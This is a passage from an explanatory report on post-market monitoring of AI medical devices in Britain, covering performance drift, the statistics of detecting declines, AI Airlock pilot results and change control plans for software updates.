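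Kopanitsa did not study what happened to patients, so it is hard to say how much these declines matter to them. A fall in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78 means the ward system ranked 78 out of 100 pairs of patients in the right order, instead of 82. Poor calibration may be more serious in practice. If a ward team reviews everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold, predictions that are too high lead the team to spend time on patients who do not need it.

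The likely causes are missing and late data. In the two systems used in acute care, a growing share of the expected inputs was missing at the moment of prediction, because staff had not yet recorded vital signs or the laboratory had not finished a test. Loss of calibration was much more strongly correlated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. For the ward system, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for patient demographics. These are correlations, but they suggest that a hospital can worsen a model's performance just by changing when nurses record data.

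The tools' success in preventing intensive care admissions probably explains little of the change. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient who then avoids intensive care, the alert counts as a false alarm in the records. This could help explain why all four systems came to overestimate risk, and why the two that prompted staff to act on deteriorating patients overestimated it most. However, the share of ward patients who went to intensive care barely changed, staying between 8.7% and 9.1%.

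The study covers four anonymous systems in one organisation, which is limited evidence about British hospitals. It is still useful because it gives before-and-after figures for systems that nobody altered, while most published tests of medical AI measure performance only once.

A second set of cases comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms that the clinic built and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Two of them stopped running. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, received no images after somebody changed the description attached to a series of MRI scans. A change to the clinic's computer systems cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The clinic retired the prostate algorithm because another model could do the job.

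A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often produced no outline. Specialists then had to draw it by hand, and the median time to finish a case rose from 19 minutes to 44. In a fourth example, a new user meant to act on the results of a kidney stone program but acted on another program's results by mistake. Such actions can add information to a patient's record.

These faults are not drift in the statistical sense. An accuracy test on stored images would have found nothing wrong with the two programs that stopped running, but patients were not getting the benefit that a regulator would assume when approving such a device. In Britain the 2024 Regulations would exempt in-house programs like these, though the same faults could presumably affect a commercial product.

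Vela and colleagues tested 128 combinations of models and datasets and found that performance declined over time in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, points out that the combinations came from many fields and that the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will get worse. It describes decline over time as a risk rather than a universal or inevitable outcome.

There is therefore good evidence that devices can get worse without anyone changing them, but little good evidence of how often this happens. These studies did not use a random sample of systems, and researchers may be more inclined to publish a decline than stable performance. Rotalinti and colleagues expect that models trained on large, stable datasets, or used on populations that change little, may need few updates. If so, monitoring every device equally closely would waste effort.

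### Locked, updated and continuously learning systems

A locked system keeps the same internal settings until its manufacturer replaces it. A periodically updated system is locked between releases, each of which is a version the manufacturer has retrained or modified. A continuously learning system adjusts its own settings from new data while in use, without a new release.

In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, a 2025 interview study about detecting skin cancer in primary care, GPs and patients assumed that AI tools would keep learning after deployment and steadily improve. The AI researchers in the study worried instead that performance would deteriorate. A GP who believes that a tool is correcting itself has less reason to report its mistakes.

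Tallon's remark about unpredictable algorithms, as Satija reported it, also seems to assume that the algorithms learn continuously. No published count of continuously learning devices on the British market seems to exist, but they appear to be rare. Rotalinti and colleagues describe learning from separate blocks of data as a common arrangement for clinical AI in use, and treat continuous learning as an alternative. The Commission's remarks, quoted by HTN, include the phrase "as more adaptive and context-dependent AI-enabled devices are developed", which implies that most such devices are still to be developed.

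An approved body certifies a product that the manufacturer can describe and test. If the product changed itself every night, the certificate would soon describe a version that no hospital was using, and two hospitals that had bought the same device could end up with different versions. The Commission thought it would become impractical to assess such changes before sale. It also said that keeping AI models safe requires upkeep and timely updates, which the current framework does not easily allow. That point applies to ordinary new versions as well as to continuous learning.

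Tallon's remark is more accurate if "unpredictable" is read more broadly. Generative AI can give two different summaries of the same consultation even if its settings are locked, because it usually picks its words partly at random. A supporter of the reforms quoted in *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* said that generative AI "can behave differently in different circumstances" and can evolve after deployment. The first point is true of products that doctors already use, including AI scribes, though the planned monitoring might not cover scribes that only write up notes.

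ABHI (2026), the trade body for British health technology companies, told the MHRA that locked algorithms "carry risks comparable to traditional software devices" and that existing surveillance may be enough for them. It accepted that adaptive algorithms might need more.

ABHI is right that the same monitoring would not suit every device, but its comparison with traditional software understates how AI differs. A program that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight uses a fixed formula, which stays correct when the scales are replaced. The breast-screening system was also fixed, yet a small change to the mammography machine tripled the number of women it flagged. Kopanitsa's four systems were locked too, and all of them lost calibration. The case for monitoring therefore does not depend on algorithms that adapt, and its supporters would probably be more convincing if they talked about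 them less.

### Would more testing before sale be enough?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that monitoring is the wrong response to a model failing at a new hospital, because the manufacturer should have tested it at more hospitals before sale. Testing can reveal a fault before it harms patients, whereas monitoring reveals it by counting mistakes made on patients.

The studies of the best-known failures did not show a model getting worse over time, although people often cite them in arguments for monitoring. Zech and colleagues found that a model for detecting pneumonia had learned features specific to individual hospitals, so its accuracy varied widely between them. The American records company Epic sold a model that predicted sepsis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured its AUROC on their own patients at 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that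 Epic had reported. Epic revised the model the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. A larger and more varied study beforehand would probably have exposed both problems.

Evidence gathered before sale often has gaps across medicine. Tallon told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry that over five years fewer than 30% of participants in British clinical trials were women of childbearing potential, and fewer than 1% were pregnant or breastfeeding. He said this left the MHRA less confident that medicines and devices would suit these women. Developers can fill many of these gaps by recruiting different participants, without waiting for years of use.

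Testing a device at more sites before deployment cannot show how conditions will change afterwards. The clearest evidence comes from Kopanitsa's systems, which passed their tests on data from before deployment and then declined in routine use over the following months. Adding twenty more hospitals to the original tests would not have shown that staff at the hospital using them would start recording vital signs later.

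Studies also tend to be more controlled than ordinary care. *Regulating AI in healthcare*, a BMJ article, notes that a small trial may hold staffing levels and record-keeping practices constant, which a busy hospital does not. The MHRA came to a similar view after working with developers in its sandbox. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* says that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently represent real-world performance, and that monitoring should complement the evidence gathered before sale.

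How far the objection succeeds depends on the cause of the failure.

| Cause | What testing before sale can do |
|---|---|
| Differences between hospitals | Reveal most of them, if the study includes enough varied sites |
| New scanner or laboratory instrument | Cover equipment that already exists |
| Change in prevalence | Show how the share of correct alarms would change, but not when prevalence will |
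| New treatment or disease variant | Very little, if it does not exist yet |
| Change in how staff use the tool | Reveal early habits, but not those that develop over years |
| Change to the software | Test each new version before release |

More testing would therefore not prevent every failure, but it would prevent many, including some of the most notorious. This is a reason to be careful with the other half of Tallon's plan, which would probably relax some checks before sale. If the MHRA asks for evidence from fewer hospitals because monitoring will follow, patients at the remaining hospitals will be exposed to differences in performance that a study could have found first.

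Manufacturers could also do more to prepare for changes whose timing they cannot predict. They could remove a fifth of the inputs from the test data, alter the brightness of the images or halve the prevalence of the disease, and publish how much worse the device performs. A hospital would then know, for example, that its sepsis model becomes unreliable when too many laboratory results are missing, but it would still have to notice when results started to go missing.

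## Measuring a device's performance in use

The third claim in the case for monitoring is that somebody can measure how well a device works while it is in use. A hospital already has the device's answers on file, but calculating accuracy also requires the correct answers, which in ordinary care often arrive months later or never.

### The steps in monitoring

To monitor the cancer-detection software from the earlier examples, a hospital or manufacturer would have to do six things:

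1. Choose, before the software goes into use, what to measure and how bad a result must be to prompt action. They might decide to investigate if sensitivity, the share of cancers that the software flags, falls below 85%.
2. Record each scan, the software's output and the software version.
3. Find out which patients had cancer, using a reference standard, meaning the best available finding of the true answer. For cancer this is usually a biopsy.
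4. Compare the outputs with those answers, for all patients together and for particular groups, such as patients over 75 or those scanned on one machine.
5. Investigate if a result crosses the limit.
6. Correct the fault, restrict the software to patients on whom it still works, or withdraw it.

The software version is easy to forget when recording a device's performance. Without it, if accuracy drops in March, an analyst cannot tell whether the drop began with that month's software update or with a new scanner that the hospital started using the same week.

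Delegates at a February 2026 workshop said manufacturers should set up this monitoring and define the warning signals before deployment, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. They also warned that withdrawing a tool can be difficult, because staffing and routines change around it and a hospital may no longer have enough people to go back to the old way of working.

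Choosing the limits is probably the hardest of the six. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) stresses the difference between a statistically significant change and a clinically important one. A company with 100,000 confirmed cancers on file could detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89.5%, which few doctors would care about. A hospital with 20 confirmed cancers could easily miss a fall from 90% to 80%.

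A device's average performance can also hide variation over time. Experts at another workshop considered Octopath, software that examines tissue slides for cancer. Its sensitivity was about 91%, above the 90% limit, but varied noticeably from week to week. The experts attributed this to changes in the patient population and thought the variation might matter more than the average. They may be right, but sensitivity measured on a small number of slides also varies by chance. If a laboratory had 20 positive slides a week, chance alone would routinely move the weekly figure anywhere between 80% and 100%.

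Continuous monitoring usually means analysing every patient's results as they come in, so an alarm can go off on any day. In a periodic audit, somebody checks a sample of cases on fixed dates, perhaps every six months. The government has not said how continuous the new monitoring must be. In October the MHRA promised "more continuous, real-world monitoring", which suggests that continuity is a matter of degree. In its June report, the agency acknowledged that it was still unclear what to monitor, how often, and which signals should count as a meaningful change.

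The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* argues that continuous monitoring can detect problems that develop too quickly or too slowly for scheduled reviews to catch. This is convincing for sudden failures. Whether it holds for slow ones depends on what the system measures, because a dashboard that refreshes every minute cannot show this week's sensitivity if biopsy results take a month. A hospital might learn more from two audits a year, each covering 50 confirmed cancers.

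### Finding out the correct answer

In draft guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to audit AI outputs regularly against a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's final outcome. Hospitals may also use the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. The radiologist's report is available almost immediately, but the radiologist may have seen the software's result before writing it. If both missed a cancer, the audit will count the software's result as correct.

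Even an expert who works independently can be a poor standard for judging a device. Figures discussed at Octopath's workshop suggested that the software found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that chemical staining confirmed many of the extra cells. An audit against the pathologists' counts would have marked even the confirmed cells as errors.

For some conditions, there is often no confirmed diagnosis to check a device's output against. Eye2Gene predicts from retinal images which gene is causing a patient's inherited eye disease. Genetic testing is the standard for checking its predictions, but the test is inconclusive in more than 40% of these cases, according to the developer's chapter in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The developer concluded that monitoring could not reliably detect a decline in the tool's accuracy for those patients.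 Monitoring could measure accuracy for the rest, but patients with a clear genetic result may well also be easier for the software to diagnose.

A less obvious problem is that sensitivity can look too high when doctors follow up only the patients whom the software flags. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example scans 10,000 patients a year, 100 of whom have cancer, and the software has got worse and now misses 20 of them. If only flagged patients have biopsies, the hospital confirms 80 cancers, all of which the software flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If five of the missed cancers come to light that year because patients develop symptoms, the figure becomes 80 out of 85, or 94%. Both figures are higher than the software's 90% sensitivity at approval, although it now misses twice as many cancers.

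The hospital could correct for this by checking a random sample of the patients the software cleared. Suppose the software also raises 1,000 false alarms, which leaves about 8,900 cleared scans. A second radiologist who reread a tenth of them would have about 890 extra scans to read and could expect to find two of the 20 missed cancers. Each would count as ten in the calculation, so the estimate would be about right on average. But in about one year in eight the sample would contain no missed cancers, and the second radiologist might overlook some that it did contain.

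Doctors also act on the software's output, which can distort measurements of its accuracy. When a tool correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate, successful treatment can make the alert look like a false alarm. Tools that find disease tend to look more accurate than they are. For example, a radiologist looks harder at the spots the software marks on a scan and is more likely to find a cancer there. Cancers it doesn't mark get less attention, so they are less likely to be confirmed and counted as misses.

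One way to avoid this problem is to run the software silently, so that it processes real patients' data without showing staff the results. This works well for testing a tool before a hospital starts using it, or for trying out a new version alongside the old one. It is less useful for monitoring a tool that doctors already rely on, because the hospital would have to stop them using it.

### How many patients it takes

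Suppose a hospital does learn the correct answer for every patient, and wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the fall is real. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the top line is 0.493 + 0.337 = 0.830. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 69.

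Sixty-nine patients is a manageable number, but all of them must have the disease. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital must use the software on about 3,450 people to encounter that many cases.

| Fall in sensitivity to detect | Cases needed | Patients needed at 2% prevalence | Weeks at 100 patients a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80%, all patients | 69 | 3,450 | 35 |
| 90% to 85%, all patients | 253 | 12,650 | 127 |
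| 90% to 80%, in a group that makes up a tenth of patients | 69 in that group | 34,500 | 345 |

These times assume that the hospital learns each diagnosis immediately. If confirmation takes a year, a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 87 weeks to establish. For the smaller group it would take more than seven years, by which time the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software several times.

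DeepX Health, which makes a tool that assesses skin lesions for possible cancer, asked in its AI Airlock work how to monitor performance across skin tones. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, and workshop delegates heard that a developer might need ten times as much data as the country has to train a model that works reliably for every group. Good overall accuracy could hide poor accuracy for patients with darker skin for years, which is a serious fairness problem. A promise to monitor every group is therefore of little use unless it includes the number of cases expected in each.

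Pooling results from many hospitals can shorten the wait. Ten hospitals of this size would together see 69 cases in three and a half weeks, and 69 in the smaller group in about eight months. Pooling works less well for a fault at one hospital, because results from the other nine would dilute it. For rare diseases, even national numbers may be too small. Delegates discussing Eye2Gene pointed out that the usual assumption of a steady flow of performance data may not hold for such conditions.

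### A chart that updates with every case

The calculation above waits for a batch of cases and then tests it once. A cumulative-sum chart updates after each case instead, so a severe failure shows up sooner. After each patient with the disease, the analyst calculates a new score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Here Sₜ₋₁ is the previous score, and the weight wₜ depends on whether the software found the disease. For detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, the weight is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.693 for a miss and ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) = −0.118 for a found case. A miss raises the score by more than a found case lowers it, because misses are twice as likely if the software has got worse, while found cases are only slightly less likely. The score never goes below zero, which stops a long run of good results from hiding a later decline.

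Dividing both weights by 0.118 and rounding gives a version that staff could keep on paper, adding 6 points for each miss and subtracting 1 for each case found.

| Patient with the disease | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 6 |
| 3 | Found | 5 |
| 4 | Found | 4 |
| 5 | Missed | 10 |
| 6 | Missed | 16 |
| 7 | Found | 15 |

If the hospital sets the limit at 30 points, the chart takes an average of about 61 cases to signal that the miss rate has doubled. At two cases a week, that is about 30 weeks, only slightly faster than the batch test. The chart has a larger advantage when the failure is worse. If the software stopped finding the disease altogether, five misses in a row would reach the limit in less than three weeks, whereas the batch test would not give a result until all 69 cases had been collected.

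Checking this often causes false alarms. With a limit of 30, a chart for software that is working normally gives one about every 920 cases, or roughly every nine years at this hospital. That seems tolerable for one chart, but a hospital with ten AI tools and ten such charts for each would have to investigate a false alarm about every five weeks. Raising the limit would make false alarms less frequent, but real declines would take longer to detect.

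### Signals that do not need a diagnosis

Because diagnoses come slowly, developers of monitoring systems have looked for signals that are available immediately. The MHRA tested one such system in the AI Airlock pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and finished with four products. A fifth, Lenus Stratify, withdrew, according to the MHRA's *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025).

The monitoring project was the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), a dashboard made by Newton's Tree. It tracks whether an AI tool's input data or outputs have changed, and how often staff agree with the tool. Newton's Tree tried it at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde with chest X-ray software from Qure.ai and Annalise, and planned to include nearly 3,000 patients.

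The interim results showed that the dashboard worked technically, with little delay between processing an image and displaying the result. X-rays in Glasgow had twice as many artefacts (unwanted features in the image) as those in Leeds. Most of the unusual images had ordinary explanations, such as jewellery or the way the patient was standing. Glasgow's images also fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. These findings do not show that the AI was less accurate in Glasgow, but they would help a hospital decide where to look first.

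Staff in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly level. Newton's Tree suggested that the Glasgow staff might be showing automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough thought. The MHRA went further in its own analysis, writing that the pilot had identified "a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital.

That claim is too strong for this evidence. Each site had only four readers, so one person could have produced the trend, as Newton's Tree acknowledged. The study also cannot separate the effect of inexperience from that of tiredness, because the Glasgow readers were all trainees and some worked at night, while three of the four Leeds readers were radiographers with over ten years' experience who worked in the daytime. Agreement can also rise for a good reason, if trainees learn from software that is usually right. Telling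 the difference would require checking whether the readers had also started to accept the software's mistakes.

The three signals differ greatly in what they can detect. Counting the patients the software flags is a quick way to find a large change in its behaviour. At 2% prevalence, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about 116 in every 1,000 patients, or about 12 a week at a hospital with 100 patients a week. The tripling in the earlier breast-screening example would have raised that weekly number to about 35, so a count of flags would have revealed it almost at once.

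The same count is nearly useless for detecting a rise in missed cases. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the number of patients flagged per 1,000 falls only from 116 to 114. No hospital would notice that, because most flags are false alarms. This is perhaps the most important limitation of monitoring without diagnoses, since missed disease is often the most harmful error.

Changes in the inputs can be more informative. Missing data was a strong clue to the decline in Kopanitsa's systems, and a hospital can count missing blood results the same day, without knowing patients' outcomes. But input checks can fail to detect the effect of a new treatment or disease variant, as in the Covid-19 example.

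Another option is to rerun the software regularly on stored cases with known answers. This reveals changes to the software but not changes at the hospital, because the stored scans predate any new scanner or change in patients. Workshop delegates thought these test sets would need updating as a product and its uses change. They also noted that updating a test set makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

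All these signals need limits, and after the pilot the MHRA described the lack of clear methods for setting them as an unresolved challenge. Limits seem hard to set well without diagnoses, because nobody can tell whether a 10% rise in unusual images matters unless someone has measured accuracy on such images. Quick signals are therefore most useful for deciding when to carry out a proper audit, and they cannot replace one. Newton's Tree's *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* argues that proactive monitoring is a foundational requirement for digital health, but the company sells a monitoring platform, and its pilot did not test whether the dashboard reduced errors.

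### Tools that write text

Tools that generate text are harder to monitor than tools that analyse scans. A summary of a hospital stay can leave out an allergy, invent a diagnosis or give too much weight to a minor complaint. Two good summaries of the same stay can differ in almost every sentence. The output can also vary when the notes are the same, so one good summary does not guarantee another.

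AI Airlock examined this problem in its second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies chosen from 51 applicants. One was TORTUS, an AI scribe. Its developer divided the scribe's notes into chunks of text and looked for content that went beyond what a scribe is supposed to do. Such content appeared in 2.9% of chunks from real consultations, and a filter that removes invented statements reduced this to 1.3%.

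Those percentages are much higher when counted by note. The MHRA reported possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real-world notes without safeguards and 20% with them. The two sets of figures are consistent if a typical note has around 17 chunks, because a 1.3% chance in each chunk gives a 20% chance of at least one affected chunk in the note. A manufacturer could truthfully report either number, so any limit on errors must specify the unit it applies to.

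The measure also has to account for how serious the errors are. Some members of AI Airlock's expert committee thought that automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100. TORTUS narrowly missed that mark in real use, with a precision of 0.989 (roughly, 98.9% of what it wrote was supported by the consultation). Clinicians who took the other side admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes, and said that the severity of an error often becomes clear only later. The participants preferred a measure that combines frequency with severity, which seems right, since an error rate alone counts a misspelt street name and a wrong drug dose equally.

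The other main test involved Safe Summarisation, a tool that NHS England was developing to summarise patients' hospital notes. Checking every summary by hand would defeat the tool's purpose, so the team had a second language model score the summaries on, among other things, whether the source notes supported each summary (groundedness), whether the summary left anything out (completeness) and how easy it was to read. The team plotted the scores over time on a control chart, which shows when results move outside their normal range.

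To test the chart, the team created four weeks of artificial patient notes and introduced an unknown disease in the last two. The scores did not change. NHS England gave two possible reasons. The summarising model may have inferred from the surrounding text what sort of thing the disease was, so it could still write a summary. The scoring model may also have missed mistakes about the disease because it had no information about it either.

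If the summaries were still good, there was no decline to detect and the flat chart was accurate. If they had got worse, the monitoring failed because the system grading the summaries had the same gaps in its knowledge as the one writing them. Only a clinician who read the summaries could tell which had happened.

The team managed to produce a visible decline by deleting the symptoms and other context from the notes of patients with the new disease. Completeness scores then fell. NHS England accepted that this was a forced result, because the tool had less information to summarise. It showed that the chart could register a large change but not that it would notice a realistic one. (The scores did respond when the team deliberately changed the model or its instructions.)

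When the team ran the same notes through the whole process 500 times, the groundedness score was 1.0 every time, but completeness varied widely. A fall in completeness would therefore be hard to detect unless it was large or lasted a long time. NHS England took the constant groundedness score as evidence that its safeguards worked. It might also mean that the scoring model, which the team had not yet calibrated against human judgement, was poor at telling grounded outputs from ungrounded ones.

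Its alternative measure of completeness seems more promising. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should be able to answer. A language model answers each one twice, first from the original notes and then from the summary, and a program scores how closely the answers match in meaning. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, the score is zero. This tests directly for omissions, which are hard to spot by reading the summary alone, but it can only find those the clinicians thought to ask about.

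Clinicians' behaviour provides another signal. NHS England measured "edit depth", which is how much users change a draft before accepting it. In a related project, edits increased after a change to the model that users disliked, so the measure can detect a decline. A fall in edits or review time is more ambiguous, since it could mean that the tool has improved or that tired staff have stopped checking. A hospital could find out which by asking a second clinician to check a sample of accepted summaries against the notes, but this is slow work of the kind that automatic monitoring was meant to avoid.

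NHS England concluded that watching for unexpected inputs and collecting quick feedback from users would detect drift better than a scoring model. It called its overall findings "cautiously positive but incomplete". The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* confirms that all of the testing used synthetic notes, so no doctor was relying on the summaries under time pressure. By April 2026, without waiting for better methods, NHS England had introduced an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries at two London trusts, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. It is unclear whether this is the same product.

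### AI Airlock's third phase

Much of the British evidence on monitoring comes from AI Airlock, but the programme produced less of it than its size suggests. Three of the seven technologies in the second phase dealt mainly with surveillance and updates: Safe Summarisation, Eye2Gene and DeepX Health's skin tool. Only Safe Summarisation went through technical testing, while the other two were discussed in workshops. The programme's "real-world testing" used retrospective or synthetic data, and the products were not used in decisions about patients. The developers tested their own products and analysed the results, though MHRA staff advised on the methods.

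Testing also lasted only about five months, which is too short to follow patients until a missed cancer is discovered. The programme's technical experts thought 6 to 12 months would have been more suitable. Participants praised the programme in an independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton, but their most consistent complaint was that they wanted it to produce clearer guidance.

In the second phase, the MHRA recommended that manufacturers justify their limits on clinical as well as statistical grounds, monitor patient groups separately where this matters clinically, and watch for signs that human checking is weakening. It also recommended that the agency itself have enough staff to handle the additional surveillance. These recommendations are not binding, and the MHRA has not yet specified a number of cases, a frequency or a size of decline that would require action.

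The third phase, on surveillance, opened in October 2026 and has much more time than the first two. The Department of Health and Social Care is providing £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). Three years would be long enough to follow a device in routine use until most of the diagnoses were known, which neither earlier phase attempted. It is not clear that the MHRA intends to do this.

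Academics and makers of related products can apply this time, as well as device manufacturers. This could help, because the hardest problems in monitoring are statistical, and a company with one product to sell has little reason to solve them for everyone. The MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November. On 20 November, its *AI Airlock* page still listed the phase as open for applications and named no participants.

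## Approving updates in advance

Suppose monitoring shows that the cancer-detection software now misses 20% of cancers instead of 10%. The manufacturer retrains it on recent scans, which brings the miss rate back to 10%. It may still be unable to release the new version, because a significant change to a device in Class IIa or above can require a new assessment by the approved body. Until that assessment is complete, hospitals must keep using the worse version or do without the software.

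If the assessment took six months, a hospital with 100 cancers a year among its scans would miss about five more than it would have with the new version. Forty such hospitals would miss about 200 more. The assessment is useful because retraining can also make software worse, and a bad update could reach all forty hospitals at once. But measuring a decline does patients little good if the update that would fix it is then delayed.

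According to HTN, the Commission warned that the difficulty of updating models under the current framework could hold back innovations that would help patients, and it wanted the MHRA to provide clear ways to manage and authorise changes in advance. The IMDRF, a forum where national device regulators agree common guidance, also acknowledges that traditional regulation can delay important software updates (IMDRF, 2026).

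### Which changes are significant

It is often hard to tell whether a change is significant. The principle of significant change comes from the annexes of the old EU directives that Great Britain kept. According to the MHRA, many manufacturers look instead to newer EU guidance, and approved bodies are still working out how to apply the principle to AI. A company therefore often has to ask about its own case.

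Panakeia, which makes software that examines slides of bowel tissue, studied the problem in AI Airlock, the MHRA's testing programme. Version 1.1 of its PANProfiler Colorectal used better-checked data and an improved model, and it performed better than version 1.0. Its intended purpose, clinical claims, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. The company concluded that current rules could in principle cover such an update but do not make clear when an improvement remains non-significant. Depending on how cautious they are, manufacturers may request a full reassessment they do not need or release a change that should have been checked.

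The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its significance. DeepX Health's skin tool currently relies on a clinician to confirm its results. If the company removed that step, the model would be the same, but its mistakes would be much more likely to reach patients. Delegates at the MHRA's February workshop concluded that significance depends heavily on clinical context and on how people use the device.

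### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan is meant to settle these questions before they arise. The manufacturer lists the updates it expects to make and explains how it will test each one, and the approved body examines this plan when it first assesses the device. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new assessment. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives three parts, and the AI Airlock work adds a fourth:

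1. **Permitted changes.** The plan states what the manufacturer may alter and how far.
2. **Test protocol.** It states how the manufacturer will test each new version, on which data, and what results the version must achieve.
3. **Impact assessment.** It explains what each change could do to patients, including its benefits, which the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service lists as part of the assessment.
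4. **Rollback.** It states when the manufacturer must withdraw a new version, what hospitals will use instead, and how the company will tell them.

Delegates noted that hospitals rolling back an update might return to the previous version, switch to a different AI version or work without AI, though they doubted that the last would always be practical. They also thought that a rollback for safety reasons should feed into the manufacturer's surveillance, so that the company cannot quietly restore the old version and take no further action.

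### A chest X-ray tool retrained every quarter

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible lung cancer on adults' chest X-rays. At approval, the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The company's plan allows quarterly retraining on recent X-rays from hospitals that already use the software.

Before each release, the company runs the new version on test X-rays that it has kept out of training, including 500 from patients with confirmed cancer. The new version must flag at least 440 of these, a sensitivity of 88%, and clear at least 88% of patients without cancer. Its sensitivity must not fall below 85% for men, for women or on any make of scanner. If it passes, a named person signs it off and a few hospitals use it first. If it fails, the old version stays in place.

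The limit is 88%, slightly below 90%, because chance affects every test. A new version whose true sensitivity is still 90% would pass about 94% of the time, while one whose true sensitivity had fallen to 85% would pass only about 3% of the time. If the company had only 50 confirmed cancers, the worse version would pass far more often under the same limit.

The company might want to make four kinds of update.

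| Update | Within the plan? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Add training images from a new scanner | Yes, if the plan covers new scanners and the test set includes images from them | The patients, the disease and the use stay the same |
| Change the alarm threshold | Only within limits set in the plan | It trades missed cancers against false alarms |
| Use the software on children | No | It was approved for adults, and children's X-rays look different |
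| Detect tuberculosis as well | No | It gives the software a new intended purpose |

A new threshold is technically the smallest of the four changes, but it can have a large effect. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 80%. If 2% of patients have cancer, the software finds one more cancer per 1,000 patients and raises 98 more false alarms. The 88% minimum for specificity would block this change, but a plan with a minimum only for sensitivity would allow it.

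Delegates generally agreed that extending a product approved for adults to children would probably be a significant change, but they disagreed about products whose stated purpose covers "all patients". A vague intended purpose could therefore give a manufacturer more freedom to make changes later, so approved bodies have good reason to insist on a precise one.

### The British rules and the promised guidance

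The MHRA has been working on this idea since at least October 2023, when it published joint principles with the FDA and Health Canada, titled *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Under the five principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed with the device's whole life in mind. These are sensible but too general to settle a case like PANProfiler's. The MHRA said at the time that its own guidance would follow in 2024. In its report on the February 2026 workshop, the agency still described its guidance as high level and not yet put into practice.

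In October 2026 the MHRA committed to issuing draft guidance by December on "a new approach to managing changes" to AI devices. The draft did not seem to be public in the first days of December. The announcement did not mention change control plans by name, but the agency's AI Airlock report had recommended guidance on them in June. The report recommended that the guidance cover the permitted changes, the results that should trigger or stop an update, acceptance limits, version control and rollback. It also called for a clearer explanation of what counts as a significant change, taking into account the device's clinical role, how independently it works and the combined effect of earlier updates. Workshop delegates asked for templates, worked examples and rules on which updates manufacturers must tell users about.

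An approved body needs a legal basis, not just guidance, to treat changes within a plan as already assessed. The draft device regulations of May 2026 would provide one. According to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, manufacturers could make changes within an approved plan without repeated conformity assessments, provided that quality management, risk management and data from use support them. MedDeviceGuide's *UK MHRA International Reliance Pathway* (2026) expected the regulations to be adopted in December 2026, so they and the draft guidance could appear at about the same time.

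The draft provisions apply only to products that an approved body oversees, which excludes Class I devices and general in vitro diagnostics such as PANProfiler. A typical Class I product has no outside assessor to agree a plan with, and its manufacturer can already release updates on its own judgement. Change control plans would therefore not affect these products unless the MHRA reclassified them first.

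### American and European rules

The FDA developed the concept of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and accepted them for some time before a 2022 law explicitly authorised it to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026). In its December 2024 final guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. A manufacturer needs no new application for each update that follows its authorised plan, but it generally needs one to make a change outside the plan or to alter the plan itself.

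International agreement has been harder to reach than the joint principles suggest. In October 2025 BioWorld reported that the FDA and the IMDRF were "at loggerheads" over how much their guidance should cover. The document the IMDRF finalised in August 2026 gives regulators principles for designing their own rules, so a manufacturer could still need a different plan for each country.

The EU's 2017 device regulation requires manufacturers to obtain approval for certain changes that could affect a device's safety or performance, and as adopted it contained no general system of change control plans. The EU's AI Act does allow some changes to be approved in advance. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. But this exemption does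 not extend to the device regulation, so a manufacturer may still have to wait for approval of a change it planned properly under the AI Act.

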